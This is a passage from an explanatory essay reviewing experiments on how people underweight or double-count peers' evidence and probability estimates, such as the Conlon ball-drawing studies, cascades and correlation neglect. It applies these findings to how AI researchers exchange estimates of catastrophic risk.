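Poor communication may have contributed. The discussions lasted 48 seconds on average, and although 83% of the usable recordings contained some exchange of information, people mentioned the colours drawn in only 48%. But poor communication was not the whole problem, because in the first experiment a report from the experimenter made matters worse.

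Participants might still have distrusted the experimenter or doubted that their partner remembered correctly. In the second experiment, Conlon and colleagues tested this by putting both partners in the same booth, where each could watch the other draw. The researchers had expected participants to weight both sets of draws equally, but participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, or 60% less according to the modified Bayes' rule. They can't have thought their partner was worse at the task, since drawing a ball takes no skill.

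In other rounds, the experimenter read out the partner's balls one at a time, reported them before the participant had drawn, or asked for no guess until the participant knew both sets. None of these changes clearly removed the gap, but the experiment was too small to show that they made no difference. The pandemic stopped it at 292 of a planned 800 people, and two of the three results are not statistically significant on their own.

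Higher pay didn't reduce the gap either. The gap was 52% in the half of the rounds that paid 50% more and 42% in the rounds at the usual pay, a difference that could be chance. Doubling the bonus in the online experiment had no clear effect. These results are evidence against the idea that people were too lazy to think about a partner's draws, though the largest payments in Chennai were only about half a day's income.

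Competition also seems unlikely to explain the discounting, because partners in Chennai shared the payment equally. Online, where each person was paid for their own guesses, some participants learned that their partner would make no guesses at all. These participants had nobody to compete with, but they gave their partner's draws 22% less weight than their own, compared with 12% less among participants whose partner did guess.

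Most people in the online experiment didn't know they were discounting their partner's draws. At the end, 77% said they had treated their own and their partner's draws the same, but these people still gave their partner's draws 15% less weight. Another 14% said they had used their own draws more, often because they happened to get more of them, which is a good reason. So asking experts whether they considered their colleagues' evidence may reveal little about whether they gave it enough weight.

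Memory may explain part of the gap. Among online participants, 60% correctly recalled their own draws from the last round and 55% recalled their partner's. Among those who recalled both perfectly, the partner's draws still counted for 9% less than their own, a marginally significant difference. Conlon and colleagues didn't vary what people remembered, so they can't tell how much forgetting contributed to the gap.

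### Does it matter who pressed the button?

The most informative test was in the online experiment, with participants from the United States and Britain. Participants normally clicked on a picture of an urn to draw each of their own balls, and a partner's balls then appeared without any clicking. Conlon and colleagues removed the clicking for one group, so both sets of balls appeared in the same animation and differed only in whether they were labelled "Your" or "Partner's". The gap shrank from 19% to 4%.

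This suggests that people give extra weight to evidence they took some action to get. An earlier version of *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2022) called this an "ownership effect" and compared it with people's tendency to overvalue goods they own. The 2026 version puts more emphasis on attention, suggesting that evidence people actively gathered may come to mind more strongly when they guess. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

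There are two reasons not to make too much of the 4%. First, according to the modified Bayes' rule, people in the group without clicking still gave a partner's draws 22% less weight than their own, a statistically significant gap. Second, removing the clicks hardly changed how much people used the evidence overall, because the effect of a partner's draw rose from 0.42 to 0.46 while the effect of their own draw fell from 0.53 to 0.48. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people might learn more from others if they took an active part in uncovering others' evidence. That would be more useful than making everyone equally passive, but they didn't test it.

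In the online experiment, people discounted their partner's draws even when they had not yet seen their own. The two sets came in random order, so some people made their first guess after seeing only the partner's draws, and they responded 17% less than people who had seen only their own. In the first round, before anyone had both kinds of evidence to compare, the shortfall in the reported-draws group was 36%. People may become less biased with practice, even without feedback, but an expert who is asked only once for a probability of catastrophe has no chance to practice.

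### Why is the gap 17% in one place and 87% in another?

Some of the variation is chance. In the first Chennai experiment, the gap was larger when people heard the draws from the experimenter than when they learned them through discussion (87% against 54%). In the second, it was smaller (58% against 87%). There is no plausible reason for the order to reverse within a few months in the same city. If we ignore uncertainty about people's response to their own draws, a rough 95% range for the gap when the experimenter reported the draws runs from 45% to complete neglect in the first experiment, and from 11% to complete neglect in the second.

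The same calculation gives 10% to 25% online, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the Chennai and online results. Conlon and colleagues point out that online participants never met their partner, and that clicking a button is less absorbing than putting a hand into an urn. If these differences matter, the effect should be larger when people gather evidence through real work. Online participants also had about 15 years of education on average, against 8 or 9 in Chennai, but less educated people did not discount significantly more within any of the experiments. In the first experiment, the point estimates suggest they discounted less.

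The instructions also differed. During practice, people in Chennai heard the tip "the more balls you draw, the more confident you can be in your guess". The 2022 version acknowledges that some might have taken this to mean that their own draws were worth more than someone else's. Online participants didn't get the tip. Before starting, they also had to correctly answer a question about whether both partners were drawing from the same urn, and 9% got it wrong at first. The published comprehension questions for Chennai don't include this one, so some people there may have thought a partner's draws came from a different urn, although this is hard to believe of those who sat and watched.

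None of these percentages can be taken as the size of the bias without an experiment that varies these features one at a time. The 17% estimate is the most precise, but it comes from the setting where gathering evidence took the least effort.

### What other experiments have found

The best-known exception is *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021), in which the same research group gave married couples a similar task. Wives treated their husbands' evidence like their own, while husbands responded less than half as much to evidence their wives had found as to their own, even when they knew exactly what it was. Both men and women discounted evidence from strangers, but that comparison appears to come from the first Chennai experiment, so it isn't a separate replication. The wives' behaviour shows that people can give another person's evidence full weight, and that the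 relationship matters. It is unknown whether colleagues in a laboratory are more like spouses or strangers.

Conlon and colleagues also reanalysed an internet experiment, published by Drehmann and colleagues in 2005, in which some participants could see the evidence of everyone who had guessed before them. With the total evidence held fixed, these participants were much more likely to choose the urn that matched their own piece of evidence. But they always received their own piece last, so they may just have favoured the most recent evidence.

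The results of a newer experiment look more encouraging, but they are compatible with a lot of neglect of other people's evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) put people in groups of eight, gave each person one ball from an urn in which 60% of the balls were one colour, either red or green, and showed everybody all eight balls. About 84% then made the best choice, which was the colour with the most balls. Someone who looked only at her own ball would have made the best choice about 77% of the time, if either colour counts as right in a tie. The researchers' model of behaviour gives every ball the same weight, so it doesn't test whether people favoured their own.

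*Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) reports the result most at odds with an automatic bias against other people's evidence. Its participants had to infer what a neighbour knew from the neighbour's choices, and they neglected this evidence more than evidence they received on their own. The extra neglect disappeared when the researcher removed all uncertainty about how the neighbour behaved. Perhaps people neglect a peer's evidence mainly when they don't understand how she reached her decision. That can't explain the Chennai results, where the partner's decisions were irrelevant, but not understanding a peer's reasoning may be the bigger problem when experts exchange probabilities without giving reasons.

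Nobody seems to have repeated the Conlon experiments directly. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists six later works that cite *Not Learning from Others*. Judging by their titles, none is a replication, but the list is incomplete and may miss one. The evidence for this bias so far comes mainly from one team, although the online experiment was large and the team preregistered all three experiments.

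### Arguments are not balls

Participants are making a mistake when they discount a ball that their partner drew, but an AI researcher may be right to discount a colleague's argument. The two may share much of their evidence, as the previous section explained, or the colleague may have studied a model that has little in common with the ones that matter. The 2022 version also acknowledges that others' information can be less relevant to one's own situation.

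People also have more room to underrate each other when the evidence is real. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2026), people judged which of two colours was more common among 225 balls on a screen, a task in which taking care improves accuracy. Others then estimated how often these people had been right. They guessed 57% for a low-paid group that had been right 63% of the time, and 60% for a high-paid group that had been right 69% of the time. An expert who underrated her colleagues' competence in the same way would discount their findings even if she had no preference for her own.

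The finding about clicks may apply to only some of the disagreement over AI risk. Most of what anyone knows about AI comes from reading, and people who read about the same test all receive the evidence equally passively. The bias should be strongest when a researcher has spent months testing whether a model can deceive its developers and an outsider has only read her report. It might plausibly affect arguments too, if someone who works out a reason for optimism gives it more weight than an equally good reason she reads in a colleague's paper. But experiments with coloured balls can't show whether thinking of an argument has the same effect as drawing a ball.

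If the bias does carry over, it could affect experts' estimates a great deal. In the previous section's example, two experts who have each gone from 10% to 20% on separate evidence should both move to 36%. If each gives the other's evidence a third less weight than their own, as people did online according to the modified Bayes' rule, they will stop at 30%. In the Chennai discussions, a partner's draws counted for about a quarter as much as a participant's own, and with those weights the experts will stop at 24%.

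The same bias can keep people's estimates apart when their evidence conflicts. Suppose two experts both start at 10%. Evidence raises one expert's estimate to 20%, and equally strong opposing evidence lowers the other's to about 5%. After sharing their evidence, both should return to 10%. With the Chennai weights, they would instead end at 17% and 6%, and both might sincerely say that they had treated all the evidence the same.

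## Do people underweight peers' guesses and revisions?

In the Conlon experiments, people could learn exactly which balls a partner had drawn. Experts who compare estimates of AI risk usually learn much less. An expert may hear that a colleague's estimate is 15%, and perhaps that it was 5% last year, but has to work out what evidence the colleague might have seen.

The weight of advice measures how far a forecaster moves towards a peer's estimate. If she starts at 5%, hears 15% and settles on 8%, she has moved three of the ten percentage points, so her weight is 0.3. The scale matters for small probabilities, and in log odds her weight would be about 0.42.

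### How far do people move towards advice?

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimates and let them revise their own. People usually moved much less than halfway towards the other person's estimate. In such experiments, the average weight people give to the other estimate is typically about 0.3. Soll and Larrick (2009) showed in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* that this average can mislead, because it mixes people who keep their first estimate with people who move about halfway.

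For questions like these, the best weight is often about 0.5. If two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, the mean of their estimates has half the expected squared error of either one. A weight of w leaves (1 − w)² + w² of the original squared error, which is 58% when w is 0.3, so a person who always moves 30% of the way gets most of the benefit of averaging. More error remains with the mixture that Soll and Larrick describe. If 40% of people ignore the advice and 60% go halfway, the average weight is still 0.3, but 70% of the squared error remains.

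Giving a peer's estimate a weight of 0.3 would be ideal for someone whose errors were typically about two thirds as large as the peer's. Some people are that much better than their peers, but this can't be true of both members of a pair. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people underweight peers' estimates because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but know only the number for someone else's.

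Underweighting a peer's guess also leads to smaller errors with historical dates than it can when people have separate evidence, because the right weight can then be well above 1. In the earlier example of two experts who went from 10% to 20% and 30%, the first should then have moved from 20% to 49%. With a weight of 0.3, she would have moved only to 23%.

### Following others against one's own evidence

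Many experiments show people a peer's choice instead of an estimate. In the standard game, players take turns guessing which of two states is true, such as which of two urns is being used. Each player gets a private signal, such as a ball drawn from that urn, and sees the earlier guesses but not the signals behind them. If enough earlier players have chosen one urn, a player whose own ball suggests the other does best to follow them.

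Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments of this kind. When players would have done better on average by following others against their own signal, they failed to do so more often than not. The average player contradicted her signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although switching is the better choice once the odds pass 1 to 1. Someone whose signal had a 60% chance of being wrong would therefore usually stick to it, and be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker estimated that players earned 53% of the possible payoff in these situations, only slightly more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

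These figures may exaggerate the neglect. The players knew how likely each state was and how accurate their signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated both from the data. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that this could make rational players look irrational. Suppose a signal is right 60% of the time in a situation that comes up 20 times. About one time in eight, the signal will by chance be wrong in more than half of those rounds. Players who rightly trusted it would then seem, based on the data, to have made a mistake. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values instead of estimates.

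Çelen, Geng and Li (2020), in *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, raise another problem, that mistakes matter less in some situations than in others. When a player's signal agrees with the earlier guesses, following it might be right 80% of the time, so doing the opposite would lower her chance of being right by 60 percentage points. When the signal disagrees, following the others might be right only 60% of the time, so a mistake would lower her chance by 20 points. Players may make more mistakes in the second case simply because less depends on their choice.

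Researchers also learn little from people's choices about how strongly they weigh each piece of evidence. A player whose signal matches every earlier guess will make the same guess whether she gives the signal its full weight or half of it. To measure that weight, researchers have to ask players for probabilities.

### When a peer disagrees

De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, ran an experiment with students in London. A computer set the value of a good at either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The first player got a signal that was right 70% of the time and stated the probability that the value was 100. The second player saw this answer and stated her own probability. She then got a separate signal, also right 70% of the time, and answered again. A scoring rule similar to Brier's rewarded accurate answers.

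If both players follow Bayes' rule and the first says 70%, the second should say 70% as well. When her own signal arrives, she should go up to 84% if it agrees and back to 50% if it disagrees. De Filippis and colleagues measured the weight w that people gave to a signal in favour of 100 with the formula

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (0.7/0.3)ʷ.

Bayes' rule corresponds to w = 1, and a player with w = 2 treats one signal as if it were two. For a signal in favour of 0, the fraction is inverted.

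| What the player had just seen | Median weight |
|---|---|
| Her own signal, with nothing before it | 1.00 |
| A predecessor's answer, with nothing before it | 0.94 |
| Her own signal, agreeing with a belief based on the predecessor | 0.96 |
| Her own signal, contradicting that belief | 1.70 |
| A second signal of her own, agreeing with the first | 1.30 |
| A second signal of her own, contradicting the first | 1.00 |

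The median player took her predecessor's answer almost at face value, although a quarter of the weights were 0.13 or lower. Players discounted cautious answers most, with a median weight of only 0.48 when the predecessor had said between 50% and 67%. This was a mistake, because first players moved in the wrong direction only 3.5% of the time, so even a cautious answer above 50% almost always meant that the predecessor had seen a signal for 100.

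Players treated their predecessor's guess differently after receiving a signal that contradicted it. They gave that signal a median weight of 1.70, where 1 is correct. At that weight, a player who had followed her predecessor to 70% would fall to 36%, not 50%. She would also reach 36% if she weighted her own signal correctly but gave her predecessor's signal 30% of its proper weight. Players who had been most confident in the predecessor's direction overreacted most. Those whose first belief was above about 83% gave a contradicting signal a median weight of 3.34, while those below 67% gave it about the right weight.

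The last two rows of the table come from a control experiment in which 36 people got both signals themselves. They did not overweight contradicting signals, so the overreaction isn't just a general response to surprise. De Filippis and colleagues think players who get a contradicting signal change their minds about whether the predecessor understood his own signal.

People can easily count their own evidence twice when it conflicts with an adviser's estimate. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 50% chance of success, and an adviser tells her it is 70%. She mostly trusts him and goes to 65%. She then finds evidence that would, by itself, have taken her from 50% to 30%. Bayes' rule takes her from 65% to 44%. She may decide instead that the adviser now looks unreliable, ignore him, and go to 30%. But her 65% already allowed for the chance that he was unreliable, and her only new reason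 to doubt him is the evidence she has already used to lower her estimate.

To test this explanation, De Filippis and colleagues asked the second players in a new group of 56 people how likely it was that the predecessor had seen a signal for 100. A Bayesian who starts at 96.5% should drop only to about 95% when her own signal disagrees. The players lowered their answers substantially.

An expert who dismisses a colleague's judgement because his p(doom) is far from hers makes the same mistake. But the players in this experiment heard from the peer before getting their own evidence, whereas an AI researcher usually has her own view before hearing anyone else's. The results may differ in that order. Çelen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dominitz and Hung in which players stated their beliefs and did not overweight private evidence.

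### Do people think too little of their peers?

Çelen and colleagues measured how much people value others' guesses by asking what they would pay for them. Each player saw one ball from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from. Depending on the round, 60%, 75% or 90% of the balls in each urn were that urn's main colour. The player then named the highest price she would pay to see more evidence before guessing again. In some rounds the evidence was one or three more balls, and in others it was the first guesses of one or three other players, each of whom had seen one ball.

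A player who chooses the urn that matches her ball reveals the ball's colour, so her guess should be worth as much to others as the ball itself. When the main colour makes up 75% of the balls, seeing three more balls or three such guesses raises a player's chance of being right from 75% to 84%. Yet players offered significantly less for guesses than for balls.

Some discount was sensible, because players did not always choose the urn that matched their ball, especially when the balls were less informative. Çelen and colleagues fitted a model of random errors to test whether these mistakes explained the whole discount. They estimated that players expected others' errors to be considerably larger than they were. The discount therefore seems to have been partly justified and partly excessive, but the exact split depends on the model.

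The prices are not a reliable measure of what the information was worth. Players offered a fair amount of money for a single extra ball, which is worthless to a Bayesian because it can only confirm or cancel out her first. But confusion about the payment procedure would probably have raised the prices of both balls and guesses, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Dasaratha and He asked people directly how accurate two groups of their peers were and found that they underestimated both, as the previous section described. In the more accurate group, guesses were right 69% of the time, but people expected 60%. In log odds, a guess that is right 69% of the time is about twice as strong as one that is right 60% of the time. Someone with these beliefs would therefore give her peers' guesses about half the weight they deserve, even if she made no other mistake.

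People were also bad at telling which peers to trust. One of the groups had earned $1.25 for each correct guess and the other only 5 cents. Just 55% of people expected the better-paid group to be more accurate, and 25% expected the opposite. When two peers from different groups disagreed, people gave more weight to the better-paid one only 42% of the time. Those who were less accurate at the task were also worse at judging others.

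If people can't tell who had a reason to be careful in such a simple task, they may find it even harder with p(doom). A forecaster's carefully researched 2% and a number someone made up during an interview look much the same in a news report.

### Learning from a change of mind

A revision can reveal evidence that a single estimate does not, as Trammell's example of the sceptics and enthusiasts showed. But if a colleague revised his estimate because he heard yours, the revision mostly reflects evidence you already have.

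McKelvey and Page (1990) tested repeated revision in *Public and Private Information*. People with private evidence stated their probabilities, saw a public summary of the group's answers, then revised and saw a new summary. Perfect Bayesians would keep revising until they all answered as if they had seen all the evidence. The theory roughly predicted what people did, but they learned less from one another's answers and revisions than Bayesians would have, and combined only part of their evidence.

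The task is harder than it looks, because moving towards the group's average is often the wrong response. Suppose three people each get a signal that is right 70% of the time, and two of them estimate 70% while the third estimates 30%. The average is about 57%. Anyone who sees it can work out that two signals point one way and one the other, so the correct answer is 70%. The person at 30% should therefore move past the average to 70%, and the other two should stay where they are. If they all move to 57%, the next average will also be 57%, and they won't be able to tell from it that they have lost evidence.

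A summary can also spread one person's mistake to the whole group. If someone revises too little, the others may take the low average as evidence against the event. It is therefore hard to tell from a group's final answers whether people failed to learn from revisions or learned correctly from mistaken ones.

### Watching a partner's belief move

Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people a more detailed view of one peer's guesses. In the main version of their experiment, 100 students took a short IQ test and used a slider to estimate the chance that they had scored in the top half of their session. After 45 seconds, each student also saw the slider of a partner who had scored in the same half. For the next 45 seconds, both could move their own sliders and watch each other's move.

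On average, the partner with the lower starting estimate moved 53% of the way towards the other's, while the partner with the higher one moved only 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. The average gap between partners fell from about 28 percentage points to 14. Among students who were actually in the bottom half, the less confident partners raised their estimates by 17 points, so exchanging estimates through the sliders made them less accurate. In a comparison group whose members couldn't see a partner's slider, only 13% changed their estimate during this time.

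The two percentages don't prove bias on their own, because most students were overconfident. The distributions that Oprea and Yuksel fitted to the students' initial estimates imply that a partner's estimate is evidence of being in the top half only if it is above about 57%. A student at 80% with a partner at 65% therefore had a slight reason to raise their estimate, and some confident students were right not to lower theirs.

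Oprea and Yuksel allowed for this and still found a large asymmetry. Students responded nearly three times as strongly as they should have to estimates that pointed to the top half, and hardly at all to estimates that pointed to the bottom half. Yet the low estimates could be much stronger evidence. Under the fitted distributions, a partner's estimate of 90% multiplies the odds of being in the top half by about 1.6, while an estimate of 30% divides them by about 3.

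After 90 seconds, the students saw a test result that was right 75% of the time, and they responded about as strongly to bad news from the test as to good news. Oprea and Yuksel conclude that people treat a peer as more accurate when they like what his estimate implies. This is easier when nobody knows how accurate the peer is, as with forecasts of extinction.

It's unclear which answer people working on AI would like to be true. An employee with shares in an AI company may want the risk to be low, while someone who has spent a career warning about it may want to be proved right about the danger. If both favour the peers who agree with them, exchanging estimates could make each group more confident without making it better informed.

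The students could see every movement of their partner's slider, but the experiment doesn't show how much they learned from those movements. Oprea and Yuksel compared each student's final estimate with the partner's estimate *before* the exchange. The later movements also contained little new evidence, because neither partner had learned anything more about the test. A Bayesian would have treated her partner's movements mainly as reactions to her own. The students did not respond to the initial estimates as a Bayesian would, but it's unclear whether they also misread the revisions.

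### How people expect others to revise

To learn from someone's revised estimate, a person needs some idea of how others respond to evidence. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people's ideas about this are accurate. Participants first estimated the probability that statements were true, such as the claim that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. They then got a signal that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, and revised their estimates. Other participants saw one person's first estimate and signal, and predicted the revised estimate.

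Participants correctly predicted which way others' revised estimates would move but underestimated how far. For every 10-point rise in the correct answer under Bayes' rule, the revised estimates rose by 5.9 points, while participants predicted a rise of only 3.9. The main reason was that participants underestimated how much others would hold on to their first estimates. In log odds, people kept about 55% of their first estimate and added about 46% of the signal's strength under Bayes' rule, whereas participants expected them to keep 31% and add 43%.

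This could cause them to misread a colleague's revision. Suppose he goes from 80% to 60% after reading an unpublished report. Based on the actual averages, someone who learned nothing from the report would move to about 68%, so the further drop to 60% suggests that the report contained evidence against the event, enough to cut the odds by a factor of about 2.2. Based on the averages that participants expected, he would have moved to about 61% anyway, so his revision would seem to reflect almost no new evidence. If he had stayed at 80%, they would have overestimated the evidence in favour of the event.

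This example applies averages from many people and statements to one person, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Agranov and Detkova's participants also never had to infer the evidence behind a revision. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people learn from revisions what a Bayesian would, though it gives a reason to expect mistakes.

Participants also expected evidence to bring others closer to their own view. When two people's first estimates differed, the predictor expected the gap to shrink by about 12 points on average if the signal was right 65% of the time, and by about 17 points if it was right 90% of the time. This is reasonable in principle, since anyone who thinks a statement is true should expect most of the evidence to support it. But when a colleague doesn't move closer as expected, people may start to doubt his competence instead of asking what he knows. De Filippis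 and colleagues' players seem to have doubted their peers in a similar way when their own signal disagreed.

Even people who had given a statement a 0% or 100% chance of being true became less confident after a contradicting signal, ending with an average of 63% confidence in their original answer. Bayes' rule doesn't allow any revision from 0% or 100%, but an expert who says that AI catastrophe is certain or impossible may still be open to persuasion.

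None of these experiments used estimates of AI risk or recruited staff at AI laboratories. A direct test could show some employees a colleague's current estimate of 20%, and show others that the colleague had moved from 5% to 20%. If both groups responded equally, the second group would be ignoring the evidence in the revision. The researchers would also have to tell that group whether the colleague had revised after seeing new results or after hearing from other people, since only the first would be strong evidence of something new.

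### Doubt, difficulty or attachment?

People might give too little weight to their peers' judgements because they doubt their peers' competence, find it hard to work out what a peer's answer implies, or are attached to their own view. The experiments support each explanation to some extent.

There is fairly direct evidence that people doubt their peers' judgement. People underestimated their peers' accuracy in Dasaratha and He's experiment and probably exaggerated peers' errors in Çelen and colleagues' experiment. Dasaratha and He also asked people to combine two peers' guesses. The average answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for the accuracy people attributed to those peers, so in that task people reasoned well on average but underrated their peers.

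It is harder to tell whether people neglect a peer's guess because it is difficult to interpret or because they doubt his competence. In *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, the extra neglect of a neighbour's guess fell significantly when the neighbour was a computer program that always chose the box with more balls of the colour it had seen. This removed any doubt about the neighbour's competence, but it also made its guess easier to interpret. There was no significant extra neglect when people saw a neighbour's ball as well as his guess. Difficulty probably matters more for revisions, because people have to consider what the peer believed before, how he responds to evidence, and whose evidence he was responding to.

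The students in Oprea and Yuksel's study seem to have been attached to a flattering conclusion, whoever had reached it. Attachment to their own views doesn't explain the results, since the less confident students moved more than halfway towards their partners' views. But the Conlon experiments suggest some attachment to one's own *evidence*, since people discounted even the balls they had watched a partner draw.

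It can be impossible to tell which explanation applies. A safety researcher might put the risk at 20%, hear a forecaster say 1%, and barely change her estimate. She may think the forecaster knows too little about AI, she may have no idea how he arrived at 1%, or she may just prefer her own figure. Her weight of advice would be the same in each case.

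## When do people follow peers too much?

In most of the experiments so far, people gave their peers' judgements too little weight, but people can also follow their peers too closely, particularly when several peers repeat the same evidence.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose three reviewers decide in turn whether a new AI model is safe to release. Each starts out thinking that safe and unsafe are equally likely. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, then announces a verdict but not the test result. Ana's result is safe, so she says safe. Ben's result is also safe, and he says the same. Chloe's result is unsafe. She can work out that two results were safe and one was unsafe, so the model is 70% likely to be safe, and she should say safe too.

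Chloe would have given the same verdict if her test had agreed with the others, so a fourth reviewer learns nothing from it. He is in the same position she was in and should also ignore his own test, as should everyone after him. This is an *information cascade*, in which people rationally follow earlier choices and their own evidence stays hidden.

If a reviewer whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own test, a cascade starts as soon as one verdict is two ahead of the other. The reviewers then have about a 16% chance of settling on the wrong verdict, however many of them there are. If 100 reviewers published their test results instead, the majority would almost certainly be right. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classic results on how long such mistakes can last. A wrong cascade can last for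 ever if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be; otherwise, somebody eventually gets evidence strong enough to break it.

Cascades are less of a danger when people state probabilities. Chloe would say that the model is 70% likely to be safe, but she would have said 93% if her test had agreed with the others, so the fourth reviewer could work out her test result from her estimate. We should therefore be able to learn more about people's evidence from their estimates of p(doom) than from yes-or-no choices such as whether to sign a petition.

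### Counting the same evidence twice

Chloe made no mistake, so a cascade doesn't show that people give their peers too much weight. *Correlation neglect*, however, is a mistake in which people treat repeated or overlapping information as if it were separate.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for correlation neglect by giving two groups the same evidence in different forms. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate, and the best guess was the average of the four. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was 7.75. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw A's estimate of 12, then the average of A's estimate with each of the others, which were 10.5, 11 and 6.

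People in the second group knew exactly how the computers had produced these numbers. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and do the same for C and D. Someone who averaged the four numbers would get 9.88, because A's 12 is part of all of them. The median answer was 9.1 in this group and 8 in the other. The true number happened to be 10, so double-counting helped in this task, but it usually hurt. The group with overlapping numbers earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

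Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's double-counting with a number χ:

guess = average of the four estimates + (3/8) × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three).

A person who corrects fully for the overlap has χ = 0, and one who takes every number at face value has χ = 1. Most people had a χ close to 0 or 1. The table gives medians from Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix, for groups of 46 to 48 people.

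| What people saw | Median χ |
|---|---|
| Four separate numbers | 0.05 |
| Four overlapping numbers | 0.68 |
| The same, with triple the pay | 0.65 |
| The same, starting whenever they felt ready | 0.24 |
| The same, with a prior and other small changes | 0.39 |
| Two computers, one overlapping number | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three further numbers based on them | 0.25 |

The median varied from 0.24 to 0.68 even among the versions with four overlapping numbers, so 0.68 is not a reliable estimate of how much people double-count in general. But the results do suggest that many people could do the arithmetic and didn't notice that they needed to. Higher pay made people spend longer on the task without reducing the error, so laziness is not a good explanation. The median answer showed no error when there was only one overlapping number, but some of the error returned when people saw more numbers,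 even though the arithmetic was no harder. When people worked with both the separate and the overlapping versions, which drew attention to the difference, the vast majority answered correctly.

### When ignoring everyone pays better

Double-counting can cause much larger errors when people learn from others who also double-count. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) tested this with 168 students in London. A computer simulated 100 coin flips for each player, and the player's private signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails. Players then tried to state the sum of their own signal and all signals from earlier turns. They earned £24 for a perfect answer and 25 pence less for each unit of error.

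In one version, players took turns and saw all the earlier answers. If the earlier players have all used their information correctly, the latest answer already reflects all their signals, so the next player only needs to add her own. About 75% of players did this, and most of the others counted some signals more than once. Players followed their predecessors slightly too closely but still gained from them, earning £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned using only their own signals.

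In the other version, four players answered at once in each of six rounds. Suppose the signals add up to 12 in round one and 4 in round two. Each player in round two should add 12 to her own signal, so that round's answers add up to 4 × 12 + 4 = 52, although the signals so far add up to only 16. A player in round three therefore has to subtract three times the round-one total from the sum of the round-two answers (52 − 36 = 16) before adding her own signal.

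Only about 35% of players in round three subtracted anything, and the share was lower in later rounds, where the correct formula is more complicated. Most games ended with answers ten times too far from zero. Players would have earned much more by ignoring their predecessors and entering their own signals. On average, they would have done best by discounting what they inferred from earlier answers by 98%.

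The players received no feedback between games, and few real problems require subtracting three times an earlier total. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better or worse in a more natural setting. But people often answer in groups. Airline passengers review the same flight after reading the same earlier reviews, and AI researchers answer the same survey after reading the results of the previous one.

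The version with single turns was less harmful partly because it was short. Eyster and colleagues simulated a game twice as long, in which 81% of players followed the correct rule, 11% added up all the earlier answers and 8% used only their own signals. The last player earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by ignoring the others. A minority who double-count can eventually make the whole group's answers so misleading that people would do better to ignore them, even if most people reason correctly from what they see.

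Having more people to learn from helps if they formed their views independently. *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019) found that observing more people made guesses more accurate when those people had not been influenced by the same earlier guesses.

### Can people tell evidence from hearsay?

People who know who has been talking to whom can correct for this, but often don't. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants imagined that they had crash-landed on a planet that was either blue or red. Two thirds of the fish on each planet matched its colour. Over ten rounds, participants occasionally caught a fish. They also saw how strongly two other players, B and C, leaned towards each planet, but not what those players had caught.

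In the first experiment, B and C were artificial players who disagreed with each other. Some of the 146 participants knew that C could see B's judgements. This made C's disagreement more informative, because C must have caught enough red fish to outweigh what B had said. The evidence as a whole then favoured the red planet, but only 34% of these participants chose it. Their judgements over the ten rounds still leaned significantly more towards red than those of the other groups, so they had made some use of the information.

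Fränken and colleagues then compared each participant's judgements with several models. A model in which people take other players' judgements at face value fitted 48% of participants best, while one in which people allow for who has seen whose judgements fitted 24% best. Both models assume that people tend to repeat their previous answer. In the second experiment, real people played B and C. Among the 21 participants who knew that C could see B's judgements, the face-value model fitted 62% best and the other model 10%. In the third experiment, participants had to work out who could see whose judgements. When C could see B's, each model fitted 29% of participants best.

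These percentages are uncertain because the groups in the last two experiments were small, and the researchers added the tendency to repeat answers only after collecting the data. They also didn't preregister the experiments. Still, they found, as Enke and Zimmermann did, that a minority of people allow for overlap and a larger group mostly don't.

Fränken and colleagues argue that the face-value approach is "surprisingly robust". In the third experiment, the more sophisticated model pointed to the wrong planet because it wrongly assumed that B and C were reasoning perfectly. Participants leaned towards the right planet on average, but only by 0.29 points (standard error 0.25) on a scale running from 3 for blue to 3 for red, and fewer than half of them chose the right planet. This is weak evidence that the face-value approach works, but it does show that correcting for overlap can backfire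 if one is wrong about how other people think.

### When copying improves accuracy

Following others can help even when they have no evidence of their own to add. The experiment with eight balls by Agranov and colleagues, described earlier, had 606 participants. In its main comparison, people guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds. Of these, 82 saw every ball drawn by anyone in their group of eight, while another 152 also saw everyone's earlier guesses. A perfect reasoner would ignore the guesses, since they add no information beyond the balls.

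People who saw the guesses were right about five percentage points more often than those who saw only the balls. The advantage was clearest when the numbers of red and green balls were within 14 of each other. People who saw the guesses then made the best choice 79% of the time, compared with 73% for those who didn't. They copied others mainly in these close cases, and other people's guesses had almost no effect on them when one colour was well ahead.

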